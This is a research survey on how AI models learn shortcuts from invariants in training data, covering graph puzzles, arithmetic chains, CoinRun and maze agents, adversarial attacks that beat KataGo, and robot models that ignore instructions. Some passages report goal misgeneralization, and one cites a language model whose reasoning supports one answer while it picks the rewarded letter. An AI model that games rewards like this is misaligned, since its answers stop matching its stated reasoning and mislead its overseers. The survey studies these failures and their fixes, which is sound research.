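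The failures support this reading. In one experiment, the models first had to list the arms by pairing the first node of each with its last. Every arm had to appear, so the models did not have to choose one, but only 4 of 80 training runs learned the task. The models could find the first and last nodes but could not match them. Frydenlund infers that the difficulty lies in reconstructing an arm, which involves no planning. The order of the edges also matters, because a left-to-right model cannot use a later edge while processing an earlier one. When each arm's edges appeared in sequence, even if interleaved with those of other arms, standard training worked on small graphs.

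These results refute the claim that next-token training cannot solve the task, but every method in the table stopped working as the graphs grew. Under conditions closer to the original ones, with a fixed training set and more possible labels, naming any node on the arm as the target succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) still calls the task a textbook adversarial example for next-token learning and attributes the failure to optimisation under that objective. That explanation is compatible with these results if the failure requires both the objective and training data that never include an easier version of the first step.

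### What happens without the correct text so far

A simple way to remove the invariant is to ask only for the first node. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) did this, so its models had no earlier nodes to continue from. A small transformer learned to find the first node in graphs with up to five arms when the target was three steps from the start. At four steps it failed completely, and neither more layers nor more attention heads helped. Validation accuracy first rose to chance level, as the model learned to name some neighbour of the start. It then either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while the model memorised its training graphs.

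Bachmann and Nagarajan's account predicts this. Deleting the later nodes removes the shortcut, but it also removes what the model could have learned from those nodes.

Larger models did only slightly better. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 100 examples, reached five steps. GPT-5.4 reached seven when it had a few worked examples in its prompt and had to answer without written reasoning. Models fine-tuned on five-step graphs could sometimes solve longer graphs, of up to eight steps, even though training directly on those longer graphs never taught them to. So the models could carry out longer searches than they could discover in training. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the backward path before answering solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

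Another approach still gives the model the correct preceding text during training, but trains it to predict more than the next token. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using graphs with two arms of five nodes each. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they added. When the model also had to predict the token after next, it reached 100% with half a million examples, though it still wrote one token at a time during testing.

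Huang and colleagues proved why this helps for a simplified two-layer transformer on arms of three nodes. The additional prediction trains the first layer to attend to the target, and the second layer can then find the node that leads to it. Ordinary training entangles the signals to the two layers, so neither layer gets a clear one.

They also tested a binary tree, where the path branches at every node, so following edges no longer determines the next step. Next-token training began to work and improved with more data and larger models, which supports the view that the shortcut had been part of the problem. Predicting further ahead still worked better in most settings. It also worked much better on logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, where accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens at once.

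Models that do not write from left to right can also avoid the problem. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tested diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in varying order, on stars with five arms. The diffusion models reached near-perfect accuracy, while left-to-right models reached about 20%, the level of chance. But the diffusion models' training was unstable, and runs that did not find the backward order early could also end up guessing.

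### Graph connectivity and the limit set by depth

In the path-star task, the hard step had too little training signal. A model can also have plenty of signal for a step but too few layers to carry it out. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with models that receive a graph and must report, for every pair of nodes, whether a path connects them.

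They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. The models got every pair of nodes right on almost all new random graphs. They were also tested on graphs with two separate parts of ten nodes each, where both parts were either chains or cliques, in which every node is linked to every other. The models got every pair right on almost none of the graphs of either type.

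Two layers should be enough for these probes. Let A be a table with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and for each node paired with itself, and a 0 everywhere else. In the matrix power Aᵏ, the entry for two nodes is above zero exactly when a path of at most k steps connects them. Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which each layer can multiply three copies of its input, so the first layer can compute A³ and the second A⁹. L layers can cover paths of up to 3ᴸ steps.

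The *diameter* of a graph is the largest number of steps between any two connected nodes, taking the shortest route. Ye and colleagues proved that an L-layer model of this kind can solve every graph with a diameter up to 3ᴸ. They also proved that any such model with no negative weights fails on some graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1. In experiments, two-layer models were at least 99% accurate for pairs of nodes up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer models for pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of 9, so it is just short enough for a two-layer model to solve.

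The trained weights approximately split into two parts, which Ye and colleagues call channels. The *algorithmic channel* combines information only along edges and computes the matrix powers. The *heuristic channel* adds up information from all nodes, whether or not they are linked. Its output depends on each node's *degree*, or number of neighbours, and makes the answer "connected" more likely when both nodes have a high degree.

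This works quite well on random graphs, because well-connected nodes usually belong to the same large cluster. The pattern is a near-invariant, since some pairs break it, and it fails badly on the cliques. A node in the training graphs has about 1.5 neighbours on average, while a node in a ten-node clique has nine, so the heuristic strongly predicts that nodes in two separate cliques are connected when they are not.

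Whether the heuristic survives training depends on the balance between two kinds of pair. It raises the loss when it wrongly links unconnected pairs. For connected pairs that are too far apart for the algorithmic channel, guessing from degrees is the only way left to lower the loss, so training favours the heuristic. If the algorithmic channel can handle every connected pair, the heuristic mainly raises the loss.

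The remedy is to train only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3ᴸ. In a one-layer model, this raised the algorithmic channel's share of the weights to nearly 100%. A standard two-layer transformer trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9 solved the two-chain probes and did better on the cliques. When Ye and colleagues mixed in a small proportion of graphs with larger diameters, the simplified model still solved the chains as long as the algorithmic channel kept more than about 90% of the weights.

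Restricting the training data in this way replaces a near-invariant with a strict one, that no two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ steps apart. The model still cannot tell whether nodes further apart are connected, but the designers accept this limit to get a method that is reliable up to that distance.

The restriction can also go too far. A one-layer model can handle paths of three steps, but when its training graphs had a diameter of at most 2, it failed to extend the method to longer paths. This may explain why adding layers didn't fix the original models. By the same formula, a three-layer model can handle paths of 27 steps. A graph with 20 nodes has a diameter of at most 19, so the model's training graphs would all be within that limit, but none would be close to it. The training set therefore needs to include examples near the model's limit as well as exclude those beyond it.

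*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) found a similar effect when a model was trained to give an answer after every internal step. The model applied the same layers repeatedly to decide whether one node could be reached from another, and each step could carry information across only one edge. Yet after a single step, it was right about 65–70% of the time on paths of 12 edges. It can't have followed those paths, so it must have used some other regularity in the graphs. Training a model to answer before it can compute the answer rewards guessing, much as the graphs beyond the depth limit did.

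### Arithmetic when the order of the steps varies

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested chains of additions and subtractions, such as finding b when m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11 and b = z + 22. They trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with one to five steps and required it to answer without writing down intermediate results. They kept the numbers small by doing all arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

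When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the model reached 100% accuracy on problems of up to five steps. It scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step ones, both longer than any it had trained on. Lin and colleagues traced information through its layers and found that the model computed each intermediate result and passed it on to the next step.

Every variable in this training set came from the step just before, and because of this invariant, the model did not need to keep track of variable names. Lin and colleagues broke the invariant by shuffling the steps of the same problems, then trained a new model on the shuffled problems. On test problems in the original order, the new model's accuracy fell from 87% with three steps to 43% with five.

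Judging from the pattern of its errors, the new model seemed to add up the numbers with their signs, without working out the intermediate values. For the example above, this gives 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct, and it works in any order because the order of addition doesn't matter. If the second step were z = 11 − m instead, z would still be 0 and b would still be 22, but the shortcut would give 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23. It fails because subtracting a variable reverses the sign of every number used to compute it, which the shortcut ignores.

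Lin and colleagues used the number of subtracted variables as a probe. These are the results for five-step problems:

| Variables subtracted | Calculation order | Reverse order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 4 | 3% | 3% | 2% |

Guessing would be right about 4% of the time, so two subtracted variables were enough to bring the model's accuracy down to chance. But for the model trained in a fixed order, accuracy on seven-step problems varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables, so subtraction itself is not too hard for a network of this size.

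The regularity that the chaining shortcut exploits is weaker than a near-invariant, because the training problems often subtract variables. If the generator chose the operation and the order of its terms evenly, one in four later steps would subtract a variable, and only about a third of five-step problems would contain no such step. Combined with the first column of the table, these proportions predict an overall accuracy of about 39%, close to the 43% that Lin and colleagues measured. The data therefore distinguished the shortcut from the intended solution, and the shortcut had a high training loss. The model probably kept the shortcut because it failed to learn anything better, as in the graph problems beyond the depth limit.

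Large models from 2024 showed the same weakness when they had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. The number of steps can't explain the drop, because GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what its training data contained, and a similar pattern of errors does not prove that it uses the same shortcut. The result is also weak evidence about models that write out their working, since they can use each written result in the next step.

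### How varied spacing can defeat a positional shortcut

As with the bracket strings, the rest of the training data can determine whether a model exploits a strict invariant. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a copying task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. A trigger token appears twice among irrelevant tokens, and after its second appearance the model must output the token that followed the first.

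In every training sequence, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the copied token and the second trigger. If this number is ℓ, the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3 and the token to copy is at position ℓ + 2. If the second trigger is at position 9, for example, the answer is always at position 5. A model can therefore memorise which position to copy from for each position of the second trigger. The intended solution is an *induction head*, an attention mechanism that looks for the earlier trigger and copies the token after it, wherever that trigger is.

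The probes have unequal gaps. With one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five before the second, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3. The positional shortcut copies the token at position 5, which is usually wrong.

Kawata and colleagues proved, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that the choice depends on how varied ℓ is across the training set. If q(ℓ) is the share of sequences with a given value, the relevant quantity is

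R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all values of ℓ.

When ℓ is always 3, R is 1. When ℓ is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 8, R is about 0.27. The shortcut has to link a different pair of positions for each value of ℓ, so varying ℓ splits its training signal among many links. But every sequence strengthens the same induction head, whatever its spacing. The model learns the induction head and solves the probes when R is below a certain threshold, and fails on some of them when R is above a slightly higher one.

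Both thresholds shrink in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens, because the model must learn to match each trigger separately, which divides the signal for the induction head. More triggers therefore require more varied spacing. Longer gaps also lower R, even when the range of values is equally wide, but training on them takes more compute.

The proof covers a model trained with one large step for each of its two sets of weights, which is far from normal practice. Kawata and colleagues therefore also trained a standard three-layer transformer in the usual way. Its accuracy on the unequal gaps again rose as the spacing in its training data became more varied, but it changed from one rule to the other more gradually.

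## Game-playing agents: the coin that never moves and the Go group that never forms a loop

In the tasks so far, each training example came with its right answer. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called the agent instead acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. If the environment has an invariant, an agent can earn full reward while pursuing something other than what its designers wanted.

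### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

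The invariant is the coin's position at the right end of every level. An agent that tries to reach the coin therefore finishes each level in the same place, and earns the same reward, as an agent that tries to get as far right as possible. More levels from the same generator would not distinguish the two agents.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end, then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

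In the training levels the coin also lay next to a wall, so an agent that learned to go to the wall would have earned full reward. To test whether the agent had learned this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept moving right, through it.

The agent's critic learned a different shortcut from its actor, although both trained on the same levels. In these agents, the actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and across 950 test images, they showed no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible.

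An agent that ignores the coin will still collect many coins by accident, because they often lie on its route. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, then tested it on 50,000 new ones with the coin moved. It collected 59.13% of the coins. A baseline that ignored the coin and chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected 55.50%.

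With 50,000 levels, chance could explain a gap of only a few tenths of a point, not 3.63 points. But the gap doesn't show that the agent was looking for coins. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and got stuck less often. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

A cleaner comparison tests the same agent with the coin made invisible, which leaves its other skills unchanged. Shah, Varma and colleagues did this with their own CoinRun agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and its reward hardly changed. In a similar comparison by Langosco and colleagues, agents missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have slightly influenced some of them.

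Armstrong and colleagues also proposed a fix, a proprietary algorithm called ACE. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. ACE compared these levels with the training levels and produced two hypotheses, that the reward came from reaching the right end or that it came from getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at an image of each, and the agent then trained on its own estimate of the chosen reward. It collected 71.70% of the coins. A version that used the average of both hypotheses instead of a human choice collected 65.42%.

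This is a clear improvement, although the better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The method also needs levels that break the invariant, although nobody has to supply rewards for them.

### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues took the term *goal misgeneralization* from Shah and colleagues, who define it by three conditions. In a new setting, the model still has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal, its behaviour does not fit that goal, and its behaviour fits another goal that also fitted its behaviour in training. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything, so "go right" only has to be a good description of what the agent does.

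The term excludes two other kinds of failure. In *specification gaming*, the designers reward the wrong thing, whereas CoinRun rewards only the coin, as its designers intended. In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent in a 3D game that got stuck near the edge of the map when they turned its view upside down.

In the same game, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, any partner bot that appeared visited the spheres in the right order, so following the partner worked. Nobody had built this invariant into the game to provoke a failure. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it from one penalty to the next. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe each penalty.

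"Go right" and "follow the partner" are shortcuts in the same sense as in the bracket strings example. Calling them goals means also claiming that a short description of what the agent pursues predicts its behaviour in many new situations.

### How many exceptions remove the shortcut

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in varying shares of the levels. Randomizing it in 2% of levels cut the failure rate to roughly a third, and larger shares helped more.

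Shah and colleagues broke the invariant in a different way, by moving the coin in most of the training levels, but only within the last 20% of the level. The resulting agents collected coins wherever they were. An agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, because it stays at the end of the level until time runs out, as the team's *coinrun videos* show.

The same approach worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the mouse went to that corner even when they moved the cheese. When they then trained with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that a mouse heading for the corner ends up near the cheese anyway, so the shortcut adds only a few steps. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent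 that misses the coin gets no reward.

Langosco and colleagues did not try shares between 0 and 2%. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested shares from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, using three maze games.

| Game | Usual training level | Shortcut | Exceptions needed with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
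| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Three keys and ten chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Coin at the right end | Go right | 2% helped greatly |

So there is no single share that makes training safe. Training for much longer helped slightly in Cheese on a Dish.

An agent can fail on rare exceptions because training seldom finds the best possible policy. Suppose training stops at a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If exceptions make up a share α of the training data and the shortcut loses reward C on each one, training can end with the shortcut whenever αC is no larger than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but their theorem leaves out inductive bias and so does not predict how often training will end with the shortcut.

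Their remedy is *minimax regret* training, which looks for the policy whose worst regret on any level is as small as possible, instead of averaging over levels. The *regret* of a policy on a level is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy earns. The shortcut's worst regret is at least C, however small α is, so if C is larger than ε, a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum can't be the shortcut. In practice, a second program searches for levels with high regret and makes the agent replay them. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of this method worked with 1% exceptions, while standard training needed 10%.

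The strongest version worked in all three games with every non-zero share of exceptional levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But it calculated the best achievable reward exactly, which is rarely possible outside small mazes. When the researchers estimated that reward from the agent's own best attempts, one version did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests, because high scores on the exceptional levels were hard to achieve by chance and the estimates were therefore misleading. If the training levels contain no exceptions, the method has none to replay and works only if the program can also edit levels in ways that break the invariant.

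Exceptions can also appear when an episode runs longer than those in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it and to pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes, so it was a near-invariant that shields were useful. In longer test episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

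All of these remedies are easier to apply if someone has noticed the shortcut. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example in which the agent's policy was a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read. In the game, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. Reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. As expected, it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Training with random positions solved the problem.

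### When the goal has both a colour and a shape

The coin experiments tested whether an agent had learned to pursue an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at random locations in a maze, where going to the yellow thing and going to the line earned the same reward. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

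Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and the colour black had the weakest. Both teams used convolutional networks, so the architecture alone does not determine whether an agent follows colour or shape.

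The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that nothing in training had required them to rank objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them.

Most of the agents had trained on two goals, one after the other, and features of the first goal kept their influence after the second stage. When the goals shared a feature, the agent learned much less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent that first learns to reach red diamonds and then red crosses can rely on red throughout, so it doesn't need to learn much about crosses. Swapping the two stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences, so the order of the training data can affect which of several equally good rules an agent learns.

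### A question with nothing to ask about

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model they had not trained with rewards. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten worked dialogues. In each one, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as j + o − 6, and the computer asks for the value of each unknown letter before giving the answer. The ten dialogues serve as the training set, although the model's weights do not change.

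Every dialogue had exactly two unknowns. At least three rules fit all ten, and they differ in how many questions they ask about other expressions:

| Rule | No unknowns | One unknown | Two unknowns | Three unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about each unknown (intended) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask about each unknown, but at least once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

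Shah and colleagues tested the model on 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. It generally asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, so it had not simply learned to always ask two. But when there were none, it tended to ask a needless question. Given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6, and once told, it answered 8. The prompt began with instructions that the computer gives the value of the expression when it knows all the variables, and these instructions mentioned expressions with zero unknowns.

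The model's behaviour fits the last rule in the table. Its mistake depended on the computer's first reply always being a question, which is a narrower invariant than "two unknowns". A single dialogue without unknowns would have broken this invariant, though the experiment did not test whether one would have been enough to prevent the mistake. Gopher dates from 2021, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models do this.

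*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer counterpart of CoinRun. It trains a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always option A, and the model learns to choose answers by position. The paper also measures cases in which the model's written reasoning supports the correct answer but the model selects the rewarded letter.

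### Go groups that form a ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, so judging whether a group is safe often depends on counting its liberties correctly.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines possible continuations. *Visits* measure the amount of search per move. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

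Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacking program loses to amateurs.

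According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

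KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested an explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information mainly between neighbouring points. The network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone in both directions, adding each stone's liberties along the way. In a line of stones, these totals start at the two ends, and the correct count at any stone is its own liberties plus the totals arriving from both sides.

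A ring has no ends, so the messages keep going round. In a ring of 12 stones with three liberties, each touching only one stone, the messages arriving at a stone from each side have gone round twice after 24 steps. The count from each side is therefore six, and the stone's estimate is at least 12, so the ring looks safe when it is close to capture. The faulty rule again has the form f + hc, where f is the correct count and c is zero for any group without a loop.

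Small loops, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common in Go, and a network can recognise them directly with a few layers. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in 1,000 games. The absence of large loops is therefore a near-invariant of ordinary play, and a network would gain little by learning a more complicated count.

This is still a hypothesis, which Wu considered somewhat more than 70% likely to be broadly right. Comparisons of similar positions with and without a closed ring support part of it. Wu found that in many positions KataGo's misjudgement disappears when an edit breaks the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, which closed the ring in one of them. The network's internal activity was similar up to layer 25, then diverged strongly in a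 few channels of layer 26. Retraining on ring positions changed the same channels. These results show that the loop matters, but not that the network counts liberties more than once.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the weakness depends on convolution. They trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly instead of passing messages from neighbour to neighbour. At 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games to a version of the attack tuned against it. The weakness therefore does not require convolution. This result weakens Wu's account of why the error arises more than the idea that the program miscounts, because a transformer might still learn a similar faulty count.

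### Why self-play did not correct the error

KataGo still plays to win but misjudges the position, so its failure is not goal misgeneralization. The more important difference from CoinRun is where the training data come from. CoinRun's level generator puts the coin at the right end because someone programmed it to, and anyone who reads the code can find the rule and change it. Large rings are rare in KataGo's training data because of how the program plays, not because any line of its code excludes them.

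In self-play, both sides use the same network. If it overestimates the safety of rings, neither side is likely to attack one, so the error rarely loses a game. The shortcut can help preserve the near-invariant it relies on, and more self-play produces more data with the same gap. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

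The exceptions therefore had to come from outside. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack soon stopped working and won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. But attacks with further training succeeded again:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
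|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before retraining | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

After KataGo had trained for more than a year with added ring positions, a new attacker could still win more than half its games against it. The figures for different versions come from different attackers with different amounts of training, so they do not show that KataGo became weaker during 2023.

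A larger share of exceptions did not solve the problem either. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against an attacker, many times the share of randomly placed coins that greatly improved CoinRun agents. With a moderate amount of search, the final version nearly always beat the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. That attacker won 4% of games at 4,096 visits, but another won 42% at 65,536.

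The difference may be how varied the exceptions need to be. A few thousand randomly placed coins cover most of the places a coin can be. Rings vary in size, location and what they enclose, and KataGo learned to handle the kinds it had encountered but not a rule that covered the rest. Human players find these differences subtle and can defend one kind of ring about as easily as another.

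## Robots that read the task from the scene and ignore the instruction

The agents in CoinRun and Go learned what to do from rewards, but people can also tell a machine what to do in words. A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are recordings of the arm doing a task correctly. The intended solution is to look in the current image for the objects the instruction names, then act on them as instructed.

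To collect demonstrations, an operator typically sets up a scene and performs one task in it many times. The invariant in the resulting data is that each scene comes with one instruction. If every scene with a cabinet comes with "open the cabinet", a model can choose the right movements without using the instruction.

### How much an instruction can add to the scene

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the problem in terms of information. Let v be the scene, l the instruction and a the action. The entropy H(l | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains for someone who can see the scene. The conditional mutual information I(l; a | v) is how much of that uncertainty goes away when the person also sees the action:

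I(l; a | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v) ≤ H(l | v).

The inequality holds because the entropy being subtracted can't be negative. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(l; a | v) also measures how much the instruction helps predict the action once the scene is known.

If ten tasks are equally common in a scene, H(l | v), the entropy of the instruction given the scene, is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the scene has only one task, the entropy is zero. If 99 of every 100 demonstrations in the scene show one task and the remaining one shows another, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, so a model gains little by using the instruction even when the task is only nearly invariant.

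If each scene has one instruction and each instruction has one scene, a model can fit the data by relying on either the scene or the instruction. Its inductive bias, including what it learned before fine-tuning, determines which one it uses. Lian and colleagues conclude that such an exact match prevents a model from learning any further dependence on the instruction, which goes too far because the bound describes only the data.

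### Models without instructions

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In three of its four main suites, each scene has one task, but in the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a scene. Lian and colleagues trained a model on all four suites without instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took models trained with instructions and tested them without instructions. The table gives success rates in percent.

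| Suite | Tasks per scene | Trained and tested with instructions | Trained and tested without | OpenVLA-OFT, removed at test | π0.5, removed at test | π0, removed at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 97.8 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 68.2 | 28.0 |
| Object | 1 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 56.6 | 26.8 |
| Long | 1 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 71.6 | 15.6 |
| Goal | 10 | 97.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 3.4 |

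On LIBERO-Goal, the model trained without instructions succeeded almost exactly 10% of the time, the rate a model would get by always performing the same task. On the other suites, it did nearly as well as the model with instructions, or slightly better. The gap was also small on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark with 24 tasks, where success was 44.7% without instructions and 47.8% with them.

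A model trained without instructions is a partial-input baseline, so it shows that the shortcut is available but not that other models use it. The last three columns are better evidence of whether they do. In scenes with only one task, OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed instructions, but π0 lost most of its success without them, even though the scene already made the task clear. Some of that loss may have come from the empty instruction, which is an unfamiliar input.

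### Nonsense, missing objects and swapped instructions

Ordinary LIBERO scores can't reveal the shortcut because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted very slightly, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues explain in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025). They made larger changes to a task whose instruction was to put the salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movements. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood, and when they put a can of soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup.

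These are individual examples, and random letters don't specify a different task, so doing the usual one might be a sensible default. A better test is to keep the scene and swap in an instruction for another task that is possible there, so that the original and swapped instructions form a matched pair.

Fang and colleagues built 50 new tasks from LIBERO scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the scene's original task in 78.6%. The figures for π0.5 were 13.2% and 60.9%. When the team removed the original task's object from one group of scenes, average success on the requested tasks across three models rose from 20% to 40%. The models had therefore failed at some tasks they were able to do.

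The same thing happens on real robots. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and the requested one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. Simple classifiers could still accurately identify the requested object from the models' internal activity, which shows that the models had represented the new request even though it rarely determined where the arm went.

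Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, swapped the instructions given to OpenVLA-OFT in scenes that determine the task and in scenes that don't. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't determine the task, the model carried out the swapped instruction in 97% of trials. On LIBERO-Object, where the layout predicts the task, it carried out the swapped instruction in at most 1% of trials and completed the scene's usual task in at least 97%. A single model trained on all four LIBERO suites followed the swapped instruction in 98% of trials on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object, so a model can learn to follow instructions in one scene and still ignore them in another.

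This is good evidence that the invariant matters, but the suites also differ in other ways, so Xie and Alanwar tried to create the shortcut deliberately. They fine-tuned a model on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square painted in the corner of every training image. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the square alone identified the task, but the model did not learn to use it. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the model still followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares.

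Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the model's ability to handle instructions before fine-tuning, which left little error that using the square could reduce. Similarly, in the path-star task, models learned to follow edges first, so little error remained to make them learn to trace backwards.

### Instructions that make no sense

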